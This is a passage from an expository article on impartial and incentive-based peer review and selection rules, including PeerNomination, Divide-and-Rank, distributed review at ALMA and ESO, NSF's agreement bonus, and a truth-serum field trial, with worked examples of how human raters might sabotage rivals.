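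If the quota km/n is not a whole number, the next work in the reviewer's ranking is nominated with a probability equal to the quota's fractional part. With k = 30 places, n = 120 people and m = 9 reviews each, the quota is 2.25, so each reviewer nominates their first two choices, and also the third with probability 1/4. A candidate needs five nominations out of nine to be selected.

Like a pass mark, the rule is impartial because rejecting a rival doesn't free a place for anyone else. But here the organiser sets the standard by choosing how many works each reviewer can nominate.

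The number of winners is only roughly k. With 30 places, 130 people and nine reviews each, accurate reviewers would select about 27 on average. The organiser can correct this by adding a small amount to the quota, here 0.13, but the amount has to be set before the reviews come in. If the organiser adjusted it afterwards to get exactly 30 winners, a rater could improve their own chance by getting a rival rejected, because the quota would then rise.

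Mattei and colleagues compared the rules in simulations with 120 people. When each person reviewed at least seven others, PeerNomination found more of the best candidates than Exact Dollar Partition, and with nine reviews each it came close to an ordinary count of honest rankings. With only five reviews each, Exact Dollar Partition did better. PeerNomination usually selected too many people, by less than one on average, but it still did better overall when both rules had to select the same number.

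The number of winners can fall well short of the target if the reviewers disagree. Suppose all reviewers in the example with 120 people rank their piles at random. Each candidate then gets each nomination with probability 1/4 and has a 4.9% chance of getting at least five out of nine, so about six people win instead of 30. An impartial rule gives raters no reason to read carefully, so an organiser cannot rule this out. Lev, Mattei and Turrini (2023) have since extended the work on PeerNomination to reviewers who make errors.

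### The same reports under each rule

Suppose six people, A to F, compete for three prizes, and everyone agrees that A is the best, followed by B, C, D, E and F in that order. They are in three groups: A and B, C and D, and E and F. Each person ranks the four people outside their own group, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 Borda points from best to worst.

| Raters | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
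| A and B (each) | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D (each) | 3 | 2 | | | 1 | 0 |
| E and F (each) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An ordinary count selects A, B and C. One prize per group would go to A, C and E.

Under Exact Dollar Partition, the first group has 20 of the 36 points, the second has 12 and the third has four, so their quotas for the three prizes are 1.67, 1 and 0.33. With probability 2/3, the lottery gives the first group two prizes, the second one and the third none, and A, B and C win. Otherwise each group gets one prize, and E wins instead of B.

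In PeerNomination, the quota is 3 × 4/6 = 2, and a candidate needs two nominations out of four to win. A and B have four each, and C and D have two each, so all four win. D wins because A and B do not judge themselves or each other, and D is among the best of the candidates they do judge. If the organiser had lowered the quota to 1.5 in advance, A and C would still be certain to win, while B would win 69% of the time and D 25%, for an average of 2.9 winners.

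Credible Subset does badly with so few prizes and so many reviews. Nobody outside the top three could get into it by giving zeros, so A, B and C win together with probability 3/7, and nobody wins with probability 4/7.

Now suppose C lies and ranks F first, then E, B and A. Under Exact Dollar Partition, the quota of C's group is still 1 and C still wins, so C gains nothing by lying. But the first group's quota falls to 1.33 and B's chance of a prize drops from 2/3 to 1/3, so B is safe from this lie only if C has no wish to do harm.

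### Ranking everyone

Sometimes the organiser needs a complete ranking. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of researchers deciding whose name comes first on a medical paper and freelancers ranking each other's applications for a job.

Dividing credit impartially and then sorting people by their shares does not produce an impartial ranking, because raters cannot change their own share but can still move up the list by reducing someone else's.

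No impartial rule can always stay close to a Borda count. Suppose everyone ranks the whole group, including themselves, and everyone would tie if one rater put themselves second. If that rater moves themselves up to first, they come first in the Borda count, and if they move themselves down to third, they come last. An impartial rule must give the rater the same probability of each final position in both cases. In at least one case, it will therefore place them about half the list or more from their Borda position with a probability of at least one half.

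Kahng and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker aim, which is to put people where the ordinary rule would have put them if opinions had been slightly different. They study three methods:

- **Two halves.** Each half of the group ranks the other, and the organiser merges the two lists by taking names from them in turn. The best person in each half always comes first or second overall, even if one half is much stronger.
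- **Committee.** The organiser draws a committee at random, and each member's position depends only on the other members. To avoid clashes, each has reserved positions. On a committee of ten in a group of 100, for example, the third member can only come 3rd, 13th, 23rd and so on. If the others place this member 20th, the final position is 23rd. The committee then ranks everyone else in the gaps.
- **Several groups.** Each group ranks everyone. With g groups, each person's final position is one that another group gave them with probability (g − 2)/(g − 1). Otherwise it is more or less random.

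The last method's guarantee improves slowly as the group grows. For 1,000 people, the theorem still allows it to fail with probability 0.8. In simulations with 8 to 40 honest raters, all three methods produced rankings that agreed with the raters' opinions nearly as well as the best possible ranking did. The several-groups method was the least consistent. With four groups, each person has a one-in-three chance of a nearly random position, which would be hard to defend to an author who ended up last. The committee seems the most practical, although it ignores the opinions of everyone outside it.

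Rules that don't use chance can achieve much less. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, show that with five or more people, an impartial rule can at least return a ranking that everyone submits. Their rule uses only three people's rankings, so in a group of 100 the other 97 have no effect. Each of the three is placed by the other two, and all three together place everyone else.

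They also prove that no deterministic impartial rule can always put one person above another when all raters do. Suppose A and B are the only people being ranked, and both are raters. The rule must put whoever they both say is better first. Now suppose each claims to be the better one. B's position can depend only on A's report, which is the same as when both favoured A, so B comes second. By the same reasoning, A also comes second, which is impossible because one of them must come first.

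Secret ballots are as much of a problem here as with a single prize. Suppose everyone ranks the whole group, including themselves, and the organiser sees only unsigned rankings. Under an impartial rule, A's position cannot depend on A's own ballot. But the organiser cannot tell which ballot is A's, so A's position cannot depend on any of them. The same is true of everyone else, so the ballots have no effect on anyone's chances. An impartial rule can therefore use the ballots only if the organiser, or a computer, knows who submitted each one.

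Even a rater who cannot change their own position may care who is above them. An applicant in second place is more likely to get the job if the person in first place is weak. Olckers and Walsh describe a stricter definition by Alcalde-Unzu and others, under which raters also cannot influence who is above or below them. Cembrano and colleagues note that no deterministic rule can meet this definition and still allow everyone to reach every position. Some positive results are possible if one person's position is fixed in advance.

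### Grades

Grades are much easier to handle if students care only about their own. Giving each student the average of the grades they receive from others is already impartial, so the instructor needs no groups or lottery.

If the instructor grades on a curve, for example by giving the top tenth of the class an A, the students are rivals again. The instructor then needs one of the rules for several winners, treating the A grades as the prizes. Announcing fixed grade boundaries in advance is usually simpler, though the number of A grades will then vary. Fixed boundaries don't help if students know that employers will compare them with their classmates.

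Leaving out self-assessments can also distort the ranking when raters have different standards. Suppose student A gives themselves a 10 and student B a 9, while B gives A a 7 and themselves a 6. Both think A is better, but if the instructor ignores their self-assigned grades, B ranks higher, with a 9 to A's 7. Olckers and Walsh cite proofs that this conflict is hard to avoid in general. In a large class, randomly assigning several graders to each essay should even out most of the difference in standards.

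### Which rule to use

The table assumes that raters care mainly about their own result.

| What the organiser needs | Suitable rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two winners, without chance | Permutation rule, forwards and backwards | Guarantees only half of the top support, and one prize may go unused |
| An exact number of winners | Exact Dollar Partition with at least three groups | A weak candidate can benefit from a strong group member |
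| Roughly the right number of winners, with seven or more reviews per person | PeerNomination | Far too few people may win if reviewers disagree |
| A proven guarantee, with many more prizes than reviews per person | Credible Subset, in the version without empty rounds | The best candidate has no better chance than a borderline one |
| Separate tracks or a shared budget | Random split into voters and eligible people | Guarantees only a quarter of the best possible total |
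| A complete ranking | Random committee | Ignores everyone who is not on the committee |
| A grade for each person | Average of the others' grades, with fixed boundaries | Fails if people care about their rank |

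## Assigning reviewers so that nobody judges a direct competitor

Most of the rules so far assume that each rater has one entry and can judge anyone else's. At an academic conference, a paper often has several authors, an author may have several papers, and only a few reviewers know enough about a given paper to judge it well. A partition rule must therefore keep every reviewer on the same side as their own papers, and should still send each paper to someone who understands it.

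### Clusters of co-authors

Suppose Ana and Ben wrote one paper together, Ben and Cai wrote another, and all three also review. Both papers have to be on Ben's side, so Ana and Cai have to be there too, even if they have never met. Each further joint paper can tie more people to the same side. The organiser can therefore only move whole clusters of people and papers from one side to the other.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues examined these clusters at two meetings of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference (*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, 2018). They treated every author as a reviewer because they did not know who had reviewed.

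| | ICLR 2017 | ICLR 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 489 | 911 |
| Authors | 1,417 | 2,428 |
| Clusters | 253 | 465 |
| Papers in the largest cluster | 133 | 274 |
| Papers in the second-largest cluster | 20 | 11 |

A large cluster is workable as long as there are enough reviewers outside it. Suppose each paper needs three reviews, each reviewer takes at most six papers, and a conference has 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers. If one cluster contains 700 of each, its papers need 2,100 reviews, but the 300 reviewers outside it can write only 1,800, so no split is possible. The largest workable cluster in this example has two-thirds of the papers and reviewers. Reviewers who have no paper under review can help, because they can join either side.

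ICLR was well below this limit in both years. But the largest cluster's share of the papers grew from 27% to 30% as the conference nearly doubled in size, and the biggest conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers. Xu and colleagues' method also allows the organiser to count a shared employer or a former supervisor as a conflict, which merges clusters further.

The organiser can break up a large cluster by excusing the most prolific authors from reviewing. These authors can still submit papers, but they cannot misreport if they do not review, so they no longer link their papers together. In the 2017 data, excusing 50 authors (3.5% of the total) shrinks the largest cluster from 133 papers to 18. However, the conference loses 50 reviewers who probably know the field well.

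### Dividing, ranking and merging

Xu and colleagues call their method Divide-and-Rank. It has five steps:

1. Find all the clusters.
2. Put each cluster on one of two sides, so that the sides are about equal and each has enough reviewers for the other's papers.
3. Assign each side's papers to reviewers from the other side. Any ordinary matching method will do, including one that lets reviewers bid for papers.
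4. Have the reviewers rank their papers, and combine the rankings separately for each side. To do this, draw an arrow from each paper to the next one on a reviewer's list. Papers that form a loop, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, become a block. Sort the blocks so that every arrow between them points downwards, and order the papers within a block by any method, such as a Borda count.
5. Merge the two lists in fixed positions. If the sides are equally large, take papers from them in turn.

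Like other partition rules, this one is impartial, even for people with several papers, because no review affects the positions in the merged list.

The last step assumes that the two sides are equally good, as it does when two halves of a group rank each other. If quality is unrelated to who wrote papers together, the resulting error is usually small. With 911 papers and sides of about equal size, a paper in the middle of the list would typically end up about 15 places from where it belongs. The paper's theorem gives a much weaker guarantee, that with 95% probability no paper is more than 277 places out.

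Divide-and-Rank also respects agreement among reviewers, a property that Xu and colleagues call group unanimity. Suppose the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer who has read papers from both sets prefers all those from the first. Then the method never ranks a paper from the second set above one from the first if some reviewer has read both papers.

At an ordinary conference, no method can always meet the stronger requirement that paper A rank above paper B whenever everyone who has read both prefers A. Suppose one reviewer reads A and B and prefers A, another reads B and C and prefers B, and a third reads C and A and prefers C. Everyone who has read both papers in a pair agrees, but the three preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

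This negative result holds even if every reviewer is honest. To avoid such loops, the organiser would have to hand out papers in a few fixed bundles. With 489 papers and six per reviewer, there could be at most 97 different bundles, so many reviewers would have to read exactly the same papers.

When everyone ranks every paper, as at a small workshop, an impartial rule cannot respect every unanimous preference. A Borda count does respect them all. Xu and colleagues prove, however, that no rule can do this and also ensure that, for each reviewer, there is at least one paper whose position that reviewer cannot change. They suspect that even group unanimity conflicts with impartiality if the reviews link all the papers together, as they do at most conferences, but they prove this only for a simple case with three reviewers.

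### A four-paper example

Large conferences usually give each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score between 0 and 1, for example by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's own publications. They then choose the assignment with the highest total score, but a split rules out many of the best pairs.

Suppose A, B, C and D each submit one paper and review one. A and B study galaxies, while C and D study planets. The similarity between a reviewer and a paper is 1 within a field and 0.2 between fields. Without a split, A and B review each other's papers, as do C and D, for a total similarity of 4. There are three ways to split the four reviewers into two equal sides.

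| Split | Who reviews whom | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | Everyone reviews outside their field | 0.8 |
| A and C against B and D | A and B review each other, as do C and D | 4 |
| A and D against B and C | A and B review each other, as do C and D | 4 |

A random split keeps 73% of the similarity on average, but one time in three it puts all the best-matched reviewers on the same side as the papers they match, so they can't review them. With either of the other splits, A still reviews B, the closest rival in the field. This is safe unless the two are also racing to publish the same idea, because they no longer compete for the same place.

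Suppose that E co-authored both galaxy papers and is also a reviewer. Both papers must then be on the same side of the split, so the only equal split left is the worst one. If E agrees not to review, the organiser can choose either of the good splits.

### How much expertise a split costs

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, ask how much similarity the organiser can keep by choosing the split well. For the theory, they assume that everyone submits one paper and reviews k others. A random split then keeps at least half of the best possible total on average. They prove that no method can always keep more than

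$$\frac{k+1}{2k+1},$$

which is two-thirds for one review per person and 57% for three. To see why for one review, suppose that A is the only expert on B's paper, B on C's and C on A's. However the organiser splits these three people, at least two are on the same side, and the conference loses one of the three good matches.

When each person reviews one paper, a simple method always keeps at least two-thirds of the total match quality of the best assignment without a split. That assignment consists of rings in which everyone reviews the next person's paper. The organiser goes around each ring and puts people on alternate sides. This keeps every match in a ring with an even number of people and loses only one in a ring with an odd number, and the organiser can make sure that it is the weakest.

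To handle more reviews per person, Dhull and colleagues have the organiser give everyone one of 2k + 2 colours, where k is the number of reviews each person writes. Each colour has equally many people, and nobody shares a colour with a person whose paper they would ideally review. The organiser then tries every way of putting half of the colours on each side and chooses the division that keeps the most similarity. With three reviews there are eight colours, and any two of them are on opposite sides in 4/7 of the possible divisions. The average division therefore keeps 4/7 of the similarity, and the best one keeps at least as much. This guarantee matches the worst-case limit, but finding the best split for a particular conference is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large conference.

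The organiser can keep all of the similarity by using more than two groups. With 2k + 1 colours, each colour can form its own group, and no good match falls within a group. Three reviews per person require seven groups, and each group has to choose its winners separately. This brings back the earlier problem that several of the best candidates may share a group.

The measured losses are smaller than the worst case. The table shows results for ICLR 2018 with the actual authors, three reviews per paper and at most six papers per reviewer. The version of the ring method used here moves whole clusters.

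| Split | Similarity lost |
|---|---|
| Half of the clusters, chosen at random | 16.8% |
| Ring method | 11.7% |
| Divide-and-Rank | 11.4% |
| Ring method, with 53 prolific authors excused | 8.9% |

Choosing the split carefully gains little here. Xu and colleagues found that a random split into equal halves that ignores authorship also loses about 11%, so most of the loss probably comes from halving the number of reviewers available to each paper rather than from keeping co-authors together. Excusing the 53 authors with more than three papers also evens out the sizes of the two sides, which otherwise differ by 109 papers. In both cases, the two sides had similar acceptance rates, which supports merging them in fixed positions.

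Even when the average loss is about a tenth, some papers can lose their only competent reviewer. Dhull and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable with two groups. In their example, every paper has an expert reviewer if there is no split, but any equal split leaves at least two papers with no expert.

### Applicants who rank each other's proposals at ALMA

ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, has used distributed peer review since 2021 and does not split its reviewers into groups. Each team that applies for observing time names a member who ranks ten other proposals and writes a review of each. If that person misses the deadline, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. ALMA matches reviewers to proposals by expertise, so reviewers are likely to judge close rivals.

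According to ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*, the observatory discards the worst of each proposal's ten ranks and averages the rest. This only partly protects against sabotage. Suppose nine reviewers rank a proposal 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the tenth thinks it is the best in their set. If the tenth reviewer ranks it honestly, ALMA discards the 7, and the average is 3.67. If they rank it last, ALMA discards that rank, and the average is 4.33. The lie still worsens the average by 0.67 places because it removes an honest first-place rank. Under a plain average, it would worsen the result by 0.9 places.

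According to ALMA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers can also report that a proposal conflicts with their own, and ALMA then assigns them a different one. But a reviewer who plans to sabotage a rival has no reason to report the conflict. The other conflicts on ALMA's list mostly concern friends rather than rivals. They include close collaborators, students, supervisors and family members, according to training slides from NRAO (2022), the US radio observatory that helps to run ALMA.

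ALMA may disqualify the proposal of a reviewer who does not act in good faith, but bad faith is hard to prove. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, report that 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers, so a last-place rank given in bad faith looks just like ordinary disagreement.

Their study covers more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. Until 2019, panels of six to eight experts each judged about a hundred proposals and met to discuss them. Carpenter and Corvillón find that the rankings show similar patterns under both systems, for example by region, gender and type of observation. The top-ranked 15% of proposals cover 87% of the submitted topics in both periods. Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time. Panel members agreed about as often before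 their discussions, and 63–71% of the time afterwards.

The study does not test for strategic ranking, and its results provide little evidence of whether it occurred. If reviewers in every region and field sabotaged their rivals equally often, the patterns would stay the same. Agreement between reviewers is also an insensitive measure. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so if 5% of reviewers ranked at random, agreement would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Widespread sabotage would probably have shown up, but a modest amount would not. Some panel members were also applicants, so the older rankings are not a reliable standard for comparison. The test by Stelmakh and colleagues would not resolve the question, because it requires random assignment.

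The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the new system, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time. For example, the most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but Carpenter and Corvillón attribute this mainly to anonymity, because the advantage began to shrink in 2019, when panels still reviewed proposals but ALMA had started listing team members in random order.

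About 1,700 proposals compete for roughly 250 places at ALMA each year, so a reviewer there, as at a large conference, gains little by pushing out one rival. Carelessness may be a bigger problem. In a 2025 survey, reviewers rated 10% of each other's reviews as low quality. At that rate, about 65% of applicants receive at least one low-quality review among their ten.

### Natural splits

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) tried distributed peer review in 2018 with 172 volunteers, who each reviewed eight proposals. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, found that the volunteers agreed with each other about as much as ESO's experts did before their meetings. The trial did not affect who received telescope time, so participants had little reason to misreport, and the result cannot be used to judge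 the risk of sabotage.

In the trial, the organisers barred 60 of the volunteers from reviewing proposals for the telescope they had applied to use. ESO normally ranks the proposals for each telescope separately, so this rule would make its process impartial for anyone who applies to only one telescope. The 60 volunteers still reviewed proposals in their own broad subject, and they agreed with each other about as much as the other group, whose reviewers an algorithm had matched by expertise.

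A natural split like this avoids the problem of merging two lists, but the organiser has to choose it carefully. ALMA also compares proposals within five scientific categories before merging them. If it let reviewers judge only proposals from other categories, everyone would review outside their field, as in the worst split of the four-paper example.

The evidence on how much that would matter is mixed. In ESO's trial, 91 of 147 participants said they had struggled to judge proposals outside their expertise or might have been unfair to them. Applicants rarely rated experts' comments as unhelpful or non-experts' comments as very helpful. At ALMA, however, reviewers rated comments by experts and non-experts about equally. ALMA's survey is less open to bias because those rating the comments did not know which rank came with each one. But a well-written comment can accompany a poorly judged ranking,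 so the survey does not show that expertise is unimportant.

### Reviewing as a condition of submitting

Machine-learning conferences are also making authors review. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules for ICLR 2027. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers, authors with three or more submissions must review at least six, and only people with accepted papers at major conferences count as qualified reviewers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* adds a rule under which authors who have never published at a major venue may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

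These rules make it harder to split the reviewers. Divide-and-Rank works best if the most prolific authors do not review, but ICLR requires them to. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in the previous year, so the cap will do little to break up clusters.

Tying authors' access to a conference to their reviews can also give reviewers a new reason for sabotage. Li and colleagues simulated a conference in which only authors with an accepted paper may review. When everyone was honest, authors who could review from the start had 0.285 papers accepted per round, and the others had 0.282. When sabotage was possible, the figures were 0.316 and 0.287, because only reviewers could push rivals down. If the number of papers that authors may submit also rises with their past scores, a low score hurts a rival for longer. In simulations of such a rule, reviewers sabotaged 61% of the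 time, compared with 10% under a fixed cap. ICLR's cap does not depend on scores, and the simulated reviewers do whatever gets them the most acceptances, unlike most people in the experiments.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, from November 2026, argues that limits on submissions achieve little. In its simulation, ICLR's rule for newcomers saves about 4% of reviewing hours, and newly arrived authors lead 76% of the papers it blocks. The paper proposes reviewing in stages instead. An AI check turns back 200 of 1,000 submissions that are not ready. Each submission names one author as a peer, and the peers rank short summaries of the remaining 800 papers in sets of ten, with 20 peers ranking each paper. The best 300 get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245.

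In the simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of experts' time per submission instead of six. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. But the model treats every judgment as the paper's true quality plus random error, so these figures assume that peers are honest. Real peers would be ranking their rivals for a fixed 300 places, so they could gain by misreporting.

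This design would be easier to protect than ordinary conference reviewing. Peers receive their summaries at random, so the organiser could use the test by Stelmakh and colleagues. A split would also waste almost no expertise at this stage, because nobody has matched peers to papers. The organiser would still have to deal with clusters of co-authors.

### Why organisers rarely use impartial rules

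Organisers mostly explain their choices by workload. Carpenter and Corvillón say that ALMA gave up its panels because it needed 158 reviewers by 2019, three times as many as in 2011, and had to arrange and pay for their travel. They do not discuss impartial rules. ICLR justifies its new limits by the shortage of qualified reviewers and the number of weak papers. Kerzendorf and colleagues, some of whom worked at ESO, name two main disadvantages of distributed peer review, that the reviewers never meet and that more people see confidential proposals, but do not include strategic ranking.

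Organisers have also had few public results to learn from. The US National Science Foundation's 2013 pilot, which gave reviewers a bonus for agreeing with each other instead of using an impartial rule, never led to a published report.

The drawbacks probably also deter organisers. At a conference like ICLR, a split would make the matches between reviewers and papers about a tenth worse, and it would work best if it left out some of the most experienced reviewers, who are already scarce. The organisers have not measured how much sabotage there is, so the benefit of a split is unknown, and it may be small in such a large contest. It therefore seems reasonable for a large conference to test for strategic ranking before adopting a split. A split makes more sense in a small contest, especially if the candidates already compete in separate groups, as ESO's applicants do for different telescopes.

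## Rewarding raters for truthful reports

Unlike an impartial rule, a reward for accurate reports can give raters a reason to read carefully, and the organiser can still send each proposal to the people who know most about it. But unless the organiser audits some of the reports, they can only compare a report with what the other raters say.

### A bonus for agreeing with the group

Merrifield and Saari (2009) propose the best-known scheme of this kind in *Telescope time without tears*. It began when an astronomer had three weeks to assess 113 applications for telescope time. Under the scheme, each applicant ranks a few of the other applications in the order they think the community would choose, rather than the order they prefer themselves. A Borda count combines the rankings, and applicants whose rankings come close to the combined one move up a few places in the final list.

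If rater i ranks m applications, the measure of agreement is

$$Q_i=1-\frac{1}{\lfloor m^2/2\rfloor}\sum_{j}\bigl|r_i(j)-r(j)\bigr|,$$

where $r_i(j)$ is the position that rater i gives application j, and r(j) is j's position among the same m applications in the combined list. A rater who matches the combined order scores 1, and one who reverses it scores 0.

Merrifield and Saari tested this in a simulation with 100 applicants. Of these, 85% were competent but could not tell apart applications within ten places of each other, 10% ranked at random, and 5% deliberately reversed the order. The three types received clearly different scores. Merrifield and Saari suggest moving raters who score above 0.6 up the list and those below 0.3 down it, by at most ten places. A shift of that size is within the error that honest raters make, and it changes the outcome only for applications near the cut-off.

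The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used this scheme in its 2013 pilot, which covered one round of its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme. According to NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, applicants worked in groups of 25 to 40, and each had 30 days to review and rank seven proposals. NSF added up how many positions each proposal in a reviewer's ranking was away from its place in the combined order. With seven proposals, this total D is at most 24, and the reviewer's own proposal got a bonus of

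$$B=2a\cdot\frac{24-D}{24},$$

where a is the average gap between the scores of neighbouring proposals. Perfect agreement was therefore worth about two places.

NSF does not seem to have published a separate evaluation, but its annual report on merit review (NSF, 2016) summarises the outcome. The round attracted 131 projects, more than any of the previous 14 rounds. Reviews averaged 375 words, about 40% more than before, and NSF saved the cost of panel meetings. The officer in charge was pleased with the reviews. Other programme directors read 35 of them and judged them comparable to, or somewhat worse than, the reviews they usually received.

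These results do not show whether the reviewers were honest. The scores for each proposal varied more than before, with an average standard deviation of 0.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.44, although a bonus for agreement might be expected to reduce variation. NSF suggests that the scores varied more because there was no panel discussion. The bonus also depended on the rankings, not on these scores, so the figures are weak evidence about its effect.

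### What an unusual opinion costs

Suppose a reviewer in a group of 25 must rank proposals A to G, and the rest of the group would rank them in alphabetical order. The others think G's method cannot work, but the reviewer has used a similar method, knows that it works, and correctly believes G is the best of the seven. The table shows the bonus for three possible rankings, assuming that the reviewer's own report does not change the combined order.

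| Ranking submitted | Total deviation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G (what the group thinks) | 0 | 2 places |
| G, A, B, C, D, E, F (what the reviewer thinks) | 12 | 1 place |
| G, F, E, D, C, B, A (the group's order reversed) | 24 | None |

A reviewer who reports the honest opinion loses one place. If the reviewer conforms instead, G loses six of the 42 points it could get, or about three and a half places if the scores in the group are evenly spread. Conforming would not break the rules, because NSF asked for a forecast of the group's ranking. In the worst case, all seven of G's reviewers privately admire it, but each conforms because they expect the others to dislike it, and G comes last.

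Merrifield and Saari fear conservative choices, so they suggest telling all applicants that everyone has been encouraged to back exciting, speculative proposals. Supporting one would then no longer look like a departure from the consensus. This might help a proposal that most people recognise as exciting, but not G, whose merit only one reviewer can see. They also consider dropping the reports of the lowest-scoring raters and recombining the rest, which could remove a well-informed dissenter along with the cheats.

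Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated NSF's rules with 25 proposals, of which the top 15% got funding. They found a further problem with proposals that divide reviewers, even when all the reviewers report honestly. If half the reviewers rank a proposal five places too high and half rank it five places too low, a very good proposal loses, because it was already near the top and the favourable reviews can hardly raise it. A mediocre proposal gains, because a few enthusiastic reviews can lift it into the top 15%. Reviewers assigned a divisive proposal also tend to get a smaller bonus than other reviewers.

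The bonus deterred crude sabotage in their simulation. The applicant with the fifth-best proposal could improve their chance of funding by as much as 30% by submitting their ranking in reverse order when there was no bonus, but doing so lowered their chance by about 8% when there was one. The bonus also introduced an error of about 4% in the chances of honest applicants near the cut-off, because some accurate reviewers got a smaller bonus due to the proposals they were assigned. Naghizadeh and Liu think this drawback is acceptable, although they note that other lies may still benefit applicants.

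A small lie carries a much smaller penalty than a full reversal. If a reviewer swaps two neighbours in the ranking, D rises by only 2, and the reviewer loses a sixth of a place. The rival who moves down loses one point out of 42, or a little over half a place in a group of 25. So a reviewer whose own proposal is just behind a rival's can still gain by swapping the rival's proposal with one too weak to be a threat.

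### Asking for an opinion and a forecast

A reward for agreement makes raters report what they expect others to say. Peer prediction tries to get at their own opinions. One of the simplest versions is the robust Bayesian truth serum, which Witkowski and Parkes published in 2012. It asks each rater two questions about the same thing, for example:

1. Is this proposal excellent, yes or no?
2. What share of the other reviewers will say yes?

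The organiser scores forecasts with a quadratic rule. A rater who forecasts a chance y of a yes earns $2y-y^2$ if the person the forecast is about says yes, and $1-y^2$ if they say no. If the true chance is p, forecasting y instead of p lowers the rater's average earnings by $(y-p)^2$, so honest forecasts earn the most on average.

To reward the yes-or-no answer too, the organiser picks two other raters, j and k. Let $y_j$ be j's forecast and let δ be the smaller of $y_j$ and $1-y_j$. The organiser moves j's forecast up or down, depending on what rater i answered:

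$$y'=\begin{cases}y_j+\delta & \text{if } i \text{ says yes,}\\ y_j-\delta & \text{if } i \text{ says no.}\end{cases}$$

Rater i then earns the score of y′ plus the score of i's own forecast, both measured against what k says.

This works because i's opinion is evidence that j did not have. If i thinks the proposal is excellent, k is more likely to think so too than j's forecast implies. Rater i therefore wants the forecast to move up, and saying yes moves it up. Likewise, a rater with a poor opinion wants it to move down.

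Suppose 20% of proposals are excellent. Reviewers recognise an excellent proposal 60% of the time, and mistake an ordinary one for excellent 10% of the time. If one reviewer is impressed by a proposal, the chance that another is too is only 40%. An impressed reviewer would therefore do best to report being unimpressed if the organiser simply rewarded agreement. The table shows what happens under the truth serum if everybody else is honest.

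| j's opinion | Chance of this | j's forecast | Forecast if i says yes | Forecast if i says no | True chance that k says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not excellent | 60% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Excellent | 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.55 |

In both rows, the forecast is closer to the true chance if i says yes. The impressed reviewer earns an average of 0.75 points for the first answer by saying yes and 0.60 by saying no. A reviewer who is not impressed earns 0.85 for an honest no and 0.81 for a false yes, so the incentive is weaker but still favors honesty.

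Honesty is therefore an equilibrium in any group of at least three raters, meaning no rater gains by lying if the others tell the truth. The raters must start from the same beliefs about how common excellent proposals are and how reliable reviewers are, but the organiser does not need to know those beliefs. Earlier methods either required the organiser to know them or worked only in large groups.

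But there are other equilibria. In one, everyone says no to every proposal and forecasts that nobody will say yes. All the forecasts are then correct, and everyone earns the maximum of two points. Honest reviewers in the example earn about 1.7 points on average, so they would be better off if they all said no without reading the proposals. They might settle on this without discussing it, since "no" is an obvious choice when most proposals are ordinary. An organiser could guard against this by mixing in some proposals whose quality is already known, as instructors do when they audit student graders.

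### Paying neighbours to judge each other in India

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tried the truth serum on people who could gain from lying. They wanted to know whether neighbours could tell a lender which small businesses would make the best use of extra money. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, describes the design in *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*.

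The participants came from 1,345 households around the city of Amravati, each with a business that had at most $1,000 of capital and no paid permanent employees. The researchers put neighbours into 274 groups of about five and invited each group to the town hall for a lottery, in which a third of the participants won a $100 grant. Before the draw, participants privately ranked themselves and the rest of their group on several questions, including whose profits would rise most with the grant.

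The researchers varied three conditions independently, which gave eight versions of the exercise.

| Condition | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The person with the highest average rank got extra lottery tickets | The rankings did not affect the lottery |
| Publicity | Group members could see each other's answers afterwards | The answers stayed private |
| Payment | The truth serum, under which honest participants earned about 100 rupees ($1.70) extra on average | A fixed sum, whatever the answers |

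The neighbours knew a great deal about which businesses would earn the most from the grant. The average business earned 9.4% a month on it, while those that neighbours ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. The rankings also contained information that age, education and other observable traits did not. When the researchers picked the top third by those traits alone, the return was 13.6% a month. When they added the neighbours' rankings, it was 38%.

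When the grant was at stake, the rankings became 30% to 34% less accurate. Participants ranked relatives, friends and close peers higher, and two-thirds of them had a relative or close friend in their group. Most impartial rules would not have prevented this favouritism, but paying raters for accuracy makes lying costly no matter who benefits.

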